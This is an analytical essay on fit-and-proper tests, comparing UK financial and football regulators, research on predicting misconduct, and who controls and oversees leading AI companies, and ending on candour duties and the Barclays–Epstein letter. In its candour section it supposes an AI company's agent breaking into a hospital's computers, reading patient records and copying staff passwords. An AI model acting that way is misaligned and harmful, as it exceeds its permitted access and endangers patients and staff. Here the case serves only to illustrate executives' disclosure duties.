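An earlier version of the bill would have made the regulator consider the UK's foreign and trade policy when it vetted owners. Ministers dropped that requirement, which could have helped buyers backed by friendly governments as easily as it hurt those backed by hostile ones. The IFR can still treat politics as a financial risk. Its chief executive, Richard Monks, told City AM (*High risk club owners facing triple ultimatum from football regulator*) that it would consider whether foreign sanctions might cut off an owner's funding. It could then require the club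 to hold more cash. This is a sensible precaution against another insolvency, but it doesn't stop a state from running the club. Sovereign funds have also invested in AI companies, where insolvency would not be the only concern.

### Decisions so far

The IFR's first approvals were of private investors, so they didn't test how it would treat a buyer who answers to a government. Northampton Town was among the first clubs to go through the new process, and its prospective investors needed clearance from both the IFR and the English Football League (Brown, 2026, *Northampton investment clears IFR hurdle as Sports Alpha deal nears completion*). In November the IFR approved two American investors in Bolton Wanderers, Tim Leiweke and Francesca Bodie, after finding that they had "the requisite honesty and integrity" and enough money (Gallagher, 2026, *Regulator clears Leiweke and Bodie's Bolton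 investment*).

Manchester City may have an owner that answers to a state. Its majority owner is still the Abu Dhabi United Group, which belongs to Sheikh Mansour, vice-president of the United Arab Emirates. In September 2026 an independent commission published its decision on more than 100 charges that the Premier League had brought against the club in 2023, and found all but one group of them proven. The commission ruled that City had used "sham" contracts to inflate its revenue and reduce its costs by over £900 million between 2009 and 2018, according to Sports Illustrated's *‘Absolute Power’*. The club denies wrongdoing and has appealed, and the outcome is due by 23 January 2027.

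The commission's findings are against the club, but the IFR judges individuals, so it would have to establish what particular owners or executives did. Kogan has said the IFR will wait for the appeal before deciding whether to investigate. *Kogan puts City ownership suitability in spotlight* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying it would use its powers where there was "clear evidence of wrongdoing by individuals". Kogan has also claimed "absolute power" to make an owner sell. That is an exaggeration, because the Act lets people ask for a review of the IFR's decisions, but the IFR can remove an unsuitable owner and appoint trustees to help run a club.

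The UAE has reportedly threatened to withdraw other investments from Britain over the case. A private owner could not put that kind of pressure on a regulator. Kogan says the IFR has come under no political pressure and he would resign if ministers tried to interfere (Gallagher, *Kogan pledges independence as City ownership scrutiny looms*). A minister appoints him but can remove him only on limited grounds, such as serious misconduct or being unfit for the job. He is therefore more independent of the clubs than the league's board was, but the government that appointed him may want the UAE's money.

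If the Independent Football Regulator ever forced a sale, it would need a buyer who could afford one of the world's most valuable clubs. Some of the most likely bidders would be other state-backed funds, and the regulator could not reject them for their state backing alone.

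## Do fit-and-proper tests keep out the wrong people?

Football's new regulator has vetted too few buyers for anyone to judge its record. UK financial regulators vet thousands of people a year and formally refuse almost none of them. In 2024–25 the PRA approved 1,130 senior manager applications and the FCA approved 5,264, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025). The FCA's performance data page, *Theme 1*, gives a higher figure for the same year, 6,252 approvals out of 6,780 applications (92%), perhaps because the two counts cover different sets of applications. The previous year was similar, with over 6,000 approvals and about 500 failures of all kinds, according to FIN's *FCA reports on secondary objective progress* (2024).

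### Few refusals, more withdrawals

Most unsuccessful applications never reach a refusal, because the employer or buyer withdraws first. The pattern is similar across several kinds of review in the UK:

| What the regulator reviewed | Cases | Withdrawn | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA: senior managers, year to September 2020 | 1,360 | 98 | 0 |
| FCA: buyers of stakes in financial firms, August 2024 to May 2025 | 1,153 | 75 | 1 (provisional) |
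| FCA: new financial firms, 2024–25 | 1,784 | 506 | 12 |
| FCA: retail banks, January 2020 to March 2025 | 54 | 29 | 0 |

By December 2020, almost five years after the SM&CR began, the PRA had not formally refused a single senior manager, according to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Of the 12 refusals of new firms, the FCA's *OE-M02* attributes five to firms that had stopped answering the FCA's letters, and only two to the competence or fitness of senior managers. The FCA figures for retail banks also concern companies, so some of those 29 withdrawals may have had nothing to do with who ran the bank.

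A withdrawal can take the place of a refusal. The FCA says that when it has doubts about a buyer, it often writes that it is minded to object unless the buyer withdraws, which is usually quicker and cheaper for both sides. Employees can lose a job the same way. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2021) describes a firm that applied in October 2019 for approval to put a new recruit in a customer-facing role. Three months later the FCA told the firm it was minded to refuse, and the firm withdrew the application. The recruit lost the job offer and complained of never learning the FCA's reasons, but had no refusal to challenge before a tribunal.

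The FCA's *Information on rejection, withdrawal and refusal rate (RWRR) for applications received* (2024) notes that its statistics include firms that withdrew because their plans changed, so not every withdrawal is effectively a refusal. Older figures separate the two better. After the FSA began interviewing candidates for top posts in October 2008, 15 of the first 174 withdrew, 12 of them after an initial interview, Personnel Today reported. That timing suggests the interviews had an effect, although the FSA approved Paul Flowers as a director in the same period.

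In 2025 banks submitted 1,672 candidates to the ECB, which had concerns in 41% of its assessments, most commonly about time commitment, experience and conflicts of interest. It attached conditions, obligations or recommendations to 9% of its decisions. Banks withdrew 30 candidates, typically after the ECB signalled that it would refuse them. Withdrawals had risen from 12 in 2019 to 52 in 2021, which the law firm Allen & Overy took as a sign of a stricter approach. The ECB assessed far fewer people in 2025 than in 2021, and the proportion withdrawn was close to 2% in both years, so the lower number of withdrawals in 2025 doesn't suggest that it had become more lenient.

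Casino regulators have been more willing to refuse people openly. Atlantic City had only eleven casinos in 1985, and by then New Jersey's Commission had made formal findings against the Perlman brothers, Hugh Hefner and Hilton. These famous cases don't show how often applicants were refused, but they are a lot for such a small industry. Nevada's rules also make it harder for an applicant to avoid a ruling by withdrawing.

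### Deterrence or a weak test?

A low refusal rate could mean that unsuitable people do not apply. UK employers vet candidates before applying for their approval, and have good reason to drop anyone who looks likely to fail. Nobody outside the firm can count those people. Most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them recruiting people with the skills they needed, so it doesn't seem to have deterred many good candidates. It is much harder to find out whether it deterred unsuitable ones.

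A weak test would produce the same figures. The PRA interviews only about 5% of candidates for senior manager posts. Between August 2024 and May 2025, the FCA received 1,153 notices of purchases in advance and another 296 about purchases that had already gone through without its prior approval. It decided to take no action for the time being on 261 of those 296, and had objected to none. Many of these buyers may have been harmless people who overlooked the rules, but pre-approval cannot screen out buyers who don't ask for it.

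Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Withdrawals by new firms fell from 809 in 2023–24 to 389 in 2025–26. The FCA's *Theme 1* for the later year attributes the fall to clearer guidance and better-prepared applicants. That may well be right, but withdrawals would also fall if officials had started asking easier questions.

Withdrawal under pressure is the best documented of these explanations, and it probably accounts for most of the people regulators turn away. They are still well under a tenth of all candidates, and the counts don't show whether regulators turned away the right people. Regulators' routine statistics don't help much either. The PRA's *Authorisations Performance Report 2026/27* counts 313 senior manager cases closed between March and May 2026, without separating approvals from refusals and withdrawals.

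### Does past misconduct predict more of it?

Regulators check people's records because they expect those records to predict later behaviour. PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* describes how Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru tested that assumption on US financial advisers. They collected the disciplinary histories of 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015 from the public database of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Half of those with a record lost their jobs, but 44% found new ones within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

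That is a strong relationship by the standards of research on human behaviour, and it supports reference and disciplinary checks. But if the 7% of advisers with a record offend at five times the average rate, they account for roughly 35% of new misconduct, and advisers with clean records account for the other 65%. Only about a third of those with a record were repeat offenders, so barring everyone with a record would have excluded about two people with a single offence for each repeat offender.

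Advisers are also far from the top of a company. Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith studied chief executives and finance chiefs in *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (2015). They compared companies that the SEC had pursued for fraudulent accounts with similar companies that it had not. Executives with a legal record were more likely to have committed fraud, even though the records included offences as minor as speeding. Chief executives who owned expensive houses, cars or boats were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other people at their companies were more likely to, apparently because those chief executives ran looser controls.

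Reading much into these links would be unwise. A study that starts with known frauds can show that fraudulent executives have more speeding tickets than honest ones, but almost all executives with tickets are honest. Such a study also misses fraudulent executives the SEC didn't catch.

In *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (2019), John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana used leaked customer data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, to study 11,235 police officers, financial advisers, executives and defendants in SEC cases. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct.

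This gives some support to the American judges who thought Michael Rice's crimes outside radio were relevant to his honesty as a broadcaster. But it would be wrong for a regulator to screen people using stolen data about their marriages, and it would achieve little. If 2% of executives would commit serious misconduct, a sign that doubles the risk raises it to 4%, so 96 of every 100 people with that sign would not commit serious misconduct.

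### Does banking experience prevent losses?

Regulators usually judge competence by experience. *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Harald Hau and Marcel Thum, 2009) examined the backgrounds of almost 600 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. Members at state-owned banks had much less experience of finance and management than those at private banks, and banks with less competent boards lost more in the financial crisis.

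*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, by Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014), found nearly the opposite in the United States. Banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. They interpret this to mean that the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time.

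The two results may be compatible. Many of the German board members were politicians or others from outside finance, so the study largely compared people who understood banking with people who did not. The American directors may already have had that basic understanding, and extra expertise may have made them more comfortable with risk instead of better at spotting it. Germany's state-owned banks also differed from private ones in ways unrelated to their boards, and 29 banks are too few to separate all the possible causes.

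On this evidence, a regulator can reasonably require a bank's directors to understand banking, but has much weaker grounds for assuming that the most experienced candidate is the safest. A competence test will not stop a capable board from taking a risk that the rest of the industry is taking.

### What did the UK regime change?

When the PRA evaluated the SM&CR in 2020, 94% of the senior managers who answered its survey and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

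Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms concerned, but 120 well-chosen firms can represent an industry quite accurately. A more serious problem is that the firms were answering their own supervisor, as the PRA acknowledged.

It also cited a survey in which the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016, the year the regime started, to 66% in 2019. This survey is more independent, and so better evidence, because the employees were not judging themselves. But it covered a wider group of bank staff over time, so changes in who answered could explain part of the rise, and it had no comparison group outside the regime.

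The measured outcomes are less favourable. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut somebody's bonus, but the PRA could not confirm that the SM&CR had added anything to older rules on pay. Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA, which supervised about 7,850 senior roles, received 16 such reports on senior managers and 104 on certified staff. Those figures could mean that staff behaved well or that firms were slow to report breaches. The PRA called the number "modest" and planned to remind firms of their duty to report.

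Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret. The FCA opened 12 cases against senior managers under the regime in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but only one between January and October 2024, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The FCA was deliberately cutting its caseload at the time, so the fall is weak evidence that senior managers were behaving better.

A causal study would have to estimate how much misconduct there would have been without the regime. Researchers might be able to do this by comparing firms already under the rules with firms still waiting, because the regime reached banks in March 2016, insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. Insurers would be a poor comparison, since their top managers were under a similar regime in the meantime. The other firms might be more suitable, though an asset manager is not much like a bank and serious misconduct can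 take years to surface. The PRA's evaluation made no such comparison. The Treasury points out that many other countries have adopted similar regimes, but their popularity with governments doesn't show that they have reduced misconduct.

### A thousand candidates

Even an accurate review will make many mistakes when few applicants would commit serious misconduct. Suppose 1,000 people apply for senior posts, and 20 of them would do so. If reviewers flag 60% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980, they will catch 12 people, miss 8, and wrongly flag 49.

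| | Would commit serious misconduct | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Passed | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, the reviewers flag 61 people, 12 of them correctly, and pass eight people they should have stopped. That is a rather good review. A flagged candidate is about ten times as likely as the average candidate to commit serious misconduct, twice the ratio that Egan and his colleagues found for advisers with a record. The review also cuts the share of future offenders among those appointed from 2% to under 1%.

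Whether that is worth 49 wrong flags depends on what the regulator does with the people it flags. If it refuses them all, it turns away four innocent people for each guilty one. If it interviews them again and checks more documents, most of the 49 may be delayed by only a few weeks. The ECB is closer to the second approach, since it has concerns about two in five candidates but loses very few.

The result also depends on how common serious misconduct is. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates would commit it, the same reviewers would flag 105 people, 60 of them correctly. A review is therefore more reliable when there is already some reason for suspicion than as a routine check on people who are nearly all honest.

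The regulator in this example would never see the full table. It would know that it had refused 61 people and approved 939, and over the years it might discover the eight. It could not tell the 12 from the 49, because none of them got the job. Egan and his colleagues could measure repeat offending only because many advisers with records found new employers, which a strict regulator would prevent.

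### Fifty AI leaders

Suppose a regulator reviews 50 executives, directors and owners of frontier AI companies, the rate of serious misconduct is again 2%, and the reviewers are just as accurate. On average, one of the 50 would commit serious misconduct. The reviewers would have a 60% chance of flagging that person, and would wrongly flag two or three of the others. The regulator would refuse about three people and would probably never learn whether it had been right about any of them.

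It might instead judge the test by whether the people it approved stayed out of trouble. If it had approved all 50 without any review, there would still be a 36% chance that none of them would ever commit serious misconduct. With the review, that chance rises to 67%. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence that the test works. A single scandal would be equally weak evidence that it doesn't, because even with this fairly good review, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of those approved would commit serious misconduct.

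Waiting for more cases would not help much. If ten new leaders came up for review each year, the regulator would need a century to review 1,000 candidates, of whom about 20 would go on to offend. The companies, the jobs and the test would have changed long before then. Misconduct can also stay hidden for a long time, as it allegedly did at Wynn Resorts, so even the early results would come late.

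A review of AI leaders might still work. If one bad appointment could do enormous damage, it may be reasonable to accept several wrong refusals to prevent it, even on uncertain evidence. But a regulator that can never demonstrate its accuracy will struggle to answer a rejected founder who calls its decision arbitrary or political. The dispute over ABC's licences gives founders some reason to worry about such decisions.

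The regulator could use evidence from larger groups, for example by testing its questions on bank executives, of whom there are thousands, but it would have to assume that AI executives behave like bankers. The research on advisers and executives is also almost entirely about dishonesty and rule-breaking, so it helps little in judging whether an honest person would recognise a dangerous technology and act on the risk.

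## Who controls the leading AI companies, and who checks them?

Before a regulator could review 50 AI leaders, it would have to decide who they were. Shareholdings would be a poor guide, because some of the people with the most power over these companies own only a small part of them. This was the position in late 2026:

| Company | Chief executive | Who elects the directors | Share-offering document |
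|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints all of them | Filed confidentially in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust elects four of the seven, and the co-founders have 50.1% of the votes for the rest | Published in October 2026 |
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Sundar Pichai | Shareholders, but co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes | Listed since 2004 |
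| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders, but Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes | Listed since 2012 |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Elon Musk | SpaceX's shareholders, but Musk has most of the votes | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |

In all five cases a board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, so whoever elects the board ultimately decides who runs the company. At Meta and SpaceX, that is the chief executive himself. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion in a share sale in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale left Musk with even more concentrated power, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes. Pichai has less control, because Page and Brin could replace him if they agreed to.

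Other shareholders in a company like Meta can do little except complain or sell. Activist investors raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reported. The settlement was not a finding against Zuckerberg, but it suggests that the activists had identified a real risk to the company and could not make its management act.

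### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's share offering is the best documented of the recent ones. The company listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The public could buy only one of its five classes of stock (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

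Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that carry most of the power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can decide.

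The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to rely on its four directors to outvote the other three, or replace those four with people who would.

The votes held by Anthropic's founders far exceed their financial stakes. The holdings Financial Express lists for them total about 1.7 billion shares, roughly an eighth of the company at the offer price. Amodei has about 2%, which matches what a person close to the company told The Information, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Amazon and Google each own about five times Amodei's stake, but Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

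If a regulator copied New Jersey's 5% threshold for shareholders in a casino's parent company, it would cover Amazon and Google but none of Anthropic's seven founders. It would also leave out the trustees, whose special share gives them no claim on profits. New Jersey's other rule, which covers anyone who can elect most of the board, would include them. A thorough review of Anthropic would need to cover the seven founders, the five other directors and the trust's intended five trustees, which makes 17 people before counting any other executives.

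No regulator vets the trustees, though they are the people best placed to remove an unfit chief executive. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would elect their own successors. Their chair is now Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

It is also unclear how far the trust could go against the founders' wishes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the trust is a strong check on a chief executive who has lost his colleagues' support, but a much weaker one on united founders. The founders' special share will eventually lapse as they leave, giving the trust more power.

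Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and chair, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules normally require that committee to be independent, but they exempt companies controlled by a single holder. Most of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and pay committees. But a bank supervisor like the ECB would probably want to ask about a president who helps choose the directors supervising her and her brother.

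### What two states required of OpenAI

OpenAI has published less than Anthropic. In June 2026, it announced that it had submitted a confidential prospectus but had not made a final decision on when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Mint, *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*). Most of what outsiders know about who controls OpenAI comes from its October 2025 restructuring.

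OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, before it could turn its business into OpenAI Group, a company that can raise money from ordinary investors. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft's share, but the Foundation alone can appoint and remove the company's directors.

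The two attorneys general negotiated several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own standards. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Delaware's attorney general is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in how the company is governed.

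These conditions resemble those that Massachusetts put on Wynn Resorts, which had to separate the roles of chair and chief executive. They are stronger in that the committee can stop a product, whereas the monitor in Massachusetts could only report. But Massachusetts had also decided whether Wynn's chief executive was fit to stay, while neither attorney general can approve or reject OpenAI's chief executive.

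The Foundation's independence was also limited. At the time of the restructuring, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required it to have at least two directors from outside that board within a year. Two outsiders can question decisions and object to them, but they can't outvote the other directors. A non-profit board can dismiss a chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but Altman was back within days.

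### Governments as investors

Sovereign funds own stakes, usually of undisclosed size, in the leading AI companies. Anthropic (2025) named Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority among the significant investors in its September 2025 fundraising round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's fund has also invested in xAI.

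None of these funds can outvote the people in the table. Even if one bought every share Anthropic sold to the public, the founders and the trust would still control the company. A government could have more influence by supplying money than by voting its shares. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and other purchases, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments in September 2026. A company with bills that large may not want to offend an investor it will need again. The UAE reportedly threatened to withdraw investments from Britain over Manchester City, which shows how a state can use its investments to apply pressure.

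The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review foreign purchases that might threaten national security. The president can block a deal or order an investor to sell. The committee can examine small stakes in companies with sensitive technology, but generally only if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. Passive stakes usually escape review, as they do in New Jersey's casinos. The committee looks at who is behind an investment, so it deals with hidden state control better than football's old list did. But because its job is to review foreign investment, it has no reason to examine an American founder.

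Mint reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was discussing a US government stake in the company. The foreign-investment rules would not apply to that purchase. If it went ahead, any federal regulator that found OpenAI's chief executive unfit would be acting against a company its own government partly owned.

### Checks that look at people

Several American rules do examine the people who run AI companies, though they were written for other purposes.

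| Check | Whom it covers | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under securities law | Directors and executives of companies that sell shares to the public | Make the company publish certain convictions, charges, bankruptcies and court orders from the past ten years |
| "Bad actor" rule | Directors, executives and holders of 20% or more of the votes, when a company raises money privately | Stop the company from using the most common exemption for private fundraising |
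| Clearance for classified work | The most senior executive and certain other key managers | Keep the company from handling classified information |
| Officer-and-director bar | People who have broken the rules against securities fraud | Ban them from running companies that report to the SEC |

If Ms Hale, who had two accusers and no surviving emails, became chief executive of an AI company and took it public, the ten-year rule would not require the prospectus to mention the accusations, because the police never charged her. Even if she had been convicted, the company would only have to disclose it, because the SEC does not decide whether directors are fit. Anthropic's prospectus states, as every American prospectus must, that the SEC has not "approved or disapproved" of the shares.

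The bad-actor rule goes further because it affects the company. If a court or regulator had made a relevant order against Ms Hale for securities fraud, her company could lose its easiest route to private money for as long as she stayed, which would give investors a strong reason to want her gone. This matters most for OpenAI, which still raises money privately. But the rule relies on a list of past convictions and orders, mostly financial, so it has the same weakness as the Premier League's old test. The SEC can also waive it.

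Clearance for classified work is the closest of these checks to a fit-and-proper test. Investigators look at an executive's honesty, finances, foreign contacts, drug use and personal conduct, and officials resolve doubts in favour of national security. The accusations against Ms Hale could count here. But a refusal would not remove her from her post, because a company can give up classified work, or put it in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers and formally exclude the parent's executives from it. Clearance decisions are also confidential, so neither the public nor other regulators would normally learn the reasons.

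### Rules that look at companies

State AI laws in New York, California and Illinois apply to companies, not to the people who run them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers have had to register since November 2026. Registration may show who owns a developer, but it does not let the state reject the owner. The new office that oversees these developers is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already vets the owners of banks. New York would therefore have experienced reviewers if it decided to vet the owners of AI companies.

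California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. These rules could give a future reviewer better evidence about an AI leader than police records would, since the Wynn case showed how long executives can keep complaints from a regulator.

The EU's AI Act likewise puts its duties on the company that provides a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can order a model off the market. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks at each level of the organisation. A UK bank does much the same in its statements of responsibilities, but a UK regulator also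 approves the senior people named in them, which the Commission does not do for AI companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker than these laws because companies joined it voluntarily. Donald Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls to monitor their models during training and use;
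- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

The accord is a single page, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Mascellino also calls it voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

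The board committee comes closest of anything in the accord to holding leaders to account. A committee that hears directly from auditors could learn of a danger the chief executive would rather not discuss. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official (The Standard). But nobody outside the companies checks whether committee members are independent or understand AI. At Meta and SpaceX, the members would be directors elected by the chief executive's own votes. Expertise may not be enough either, since the Co-operative Bank's two deputy chairs knew banking and still could not stop the rest of the board.

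The external auditors have a similar problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore presumably choose its own auditor and method. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same objection to proposals for the state to license private organisations to certify AI developers. Developers would usually choose and pay these organisations, which would then have a reason to be lenient. Massachusetts avoided part of this problem at Wynn Resorts by choosing the monitor itself, although the company still paid.

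Governments have taken up the idea anyway. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five such organisations, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire one (LawAI). California's SB 813 proposed giving certified developers some protection from lawsuits. LawAI wrote that the bill had failed in that session, but Gizmodo reported in September that the governor had signed it. Certifying how a company manages risk does not involve deciding whether its chief executive should have the job.

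### Can anyone find an AI leader unfit?

If someone who runs a listed company breaks the rules against securities fraud, the SEC can ask a federal court to bar that person from serving as an officer or director of any company that reports to the SEC. The court must find that the person's conduct shows "unfitness" to serve, the same word used in fit-and-proper tests. But the court's power is narrow because the SEC must first prove a violation, and recklessness with a dangerous AI model would not be one unless investors had also been deceived.

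The SEC has already tried this against Musk, one of the people in the table. In 2018 it sued him for tweeting that he had the funding to take Tesla, his car company, private, and asked the court to bar him. They settled within days. Musk neither admitted nor denied the allegations, paid $20 million and gave up the chairmanship for at least three years, but he remained chief executive. In 2023 a jury found him not liable in an investor lawsuit over the same tweets.

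OpenAI's leaders also run a charity, and an attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's directors for serious abuse of their position. Altman could lose his seat at the Foundation this way, but the company's board would still decide whether to remove him as chief executive.

Musk is also subject to something much closer to a true fit-and-proper test, but only because SpaceX needs FCC licences to run Starlink, its satellite internet service. The law that lets the FCC ask about the character of broadcasters also applies to other radio licences, and the FCC uses its broadcasting policy as a guide in those cases. In principle, it could therefore find that SpaceX lacked the character to hold a licence because of what Musk had done, and take away its satellite licences. Musk could still run xAI, which doesn't need an FCC licence to build AI models.

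No public body can stop an American from running a frontier AI company because it doubts that person's honesty, competence or judgement about safety. The US government can block foreign investors on national security grounds and refuse executives access to classified information. Otherwise, company boards and the people who elect them decide who leads.

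## What does candour require, and could AI executives be judged by it?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, giving a lack of candour as its reason. Candour means telling a board or regulator what it needs to know, accurately and in time, even if it has not asked. No regulator has applied that standard to the head of an AI company, but UK bank executives and US broadcasters already have a similar duty to their regulators. The FCA banned Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, over two sentences in a letter, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

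### What the rules require

Senior managers at UK banks must be open with regulators. The FCA's *Senior manager conduct rules* (2016) also require them to disclose what the regulators would reasonably expect to know, even if nobody has asked. A manager who decides not to disclose something is in a better position if she looked into it first and had good reason to think it unimportant.

The UK rules also cover honesty within the bank. Examples of misconduct in the FCA's *Specific guidance on individual conduct rules* (2024) include lying to the bank or its auditors, destroying documents to mislead people, and misleading colleagues about the risks the bank is taking. The current guidance also counts punishing a colleague for being open with regulators as misconduct.

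The FCC's rule is narrower. Until 2003 it prohibited only misrepresentations and wilful omissions in written statements. The agency then extended it to spoken statements that are intentionally false or misleading, and to written statements made without a reasonable basis for believing them, according to the FCC's *Truthful Statements*. Under the FCC's *Truthful and accurate statements to the Commission*, a person may not deliberately leave out a fact if the omission makes a statement misleading, but this rule does not require anyone to volunteer information on a new subject. RKO General lost its Boston licence under a separate duty to keep applications up to date. The FCC lists up to five years in prison among the possible penalties for knowingly making false statements.

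Suppose Ms Hale, the invented applicant, now runs an AI company, and one of its agents has broken into a hospital's computers. A regulator asks whether the agent read patients' records, and she replies in writing that it did not. Her answer could go wrong in several ways:

| What happened | Under the UK rules | Under the FCC's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Lie:** she knows the agent read the records | Lack of integrity | Breach, and possibly a crime |
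| **Recklessness:** an engineer warned her that it might have, and she signed without finding out | Lack of integrity | Breach, because she had no reasonable basis for her answer |
| **Carelessness:** she checked nothing, and it did not occur to her that she might be wrong | Can breach the duties of openness and disclosure | Breach, because the answer was in writing |
| **Omission:** her answer is true, but she leaves out that the agent copied staff passwords | Breach if the regulator would reasonably expect to know | Breach if she did so deliberately and it makes her answer misleading |
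| **Honest error:** she had the logs searched properly, and the search missed something | Normally no breach | No breach |

A person is reckless, rather than careless, if she was aware of the risk. Regulators can still punish carelessness. In 2011 a licensee told the FCC that it had corrected a violation, and two months later the agency found the same violation again. The FCC did not claim that the licensee had lied, but it sought a $25,000 fine because the licensee had not made even minimal checks before certifying the correction, according to CommLawBlog's *From the FCC Police Blotter* (2012).

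### The Barclays letter

Staley met the financier Jeffrey Epstein in about 2000, when Staley ran JPMorgan's private bank and Epstein was a client. Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In July 2019 US authorities arrested Epstein on charges of trafficking minors for sex, and newspapers began writing about his links to well-known people, including Staley. Epstein died in prison that August.

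The FCA wanted to know whether Barclays had looked into the relationship. According to the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), Jonathan Davidson, a director at the FCA, spoke by phone to Nigel Higgins, the chairman of Barclays, for less than seven minutes on 15 August. He asked Higgins to explain in writing how the bank had satisfied itself that there was no impropriety.

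Bob Hoyt, the bank's general counsel, first drafted a letter in which Staley himself would set out the history of the relationship. After Staley's lawyers advised against that, Hoyt wrote a shorter letter for Higgins to sign. One draft said Staley had met Epstein only occasionally since Epstein's release from an earlier prison sentence. Higgins read a draft to Davidson on 4 October. The Tribunal found that it was Davidson who then asked for a statement that the two men had not been close, and Hoyt used it to replace the line about occasional meetings.

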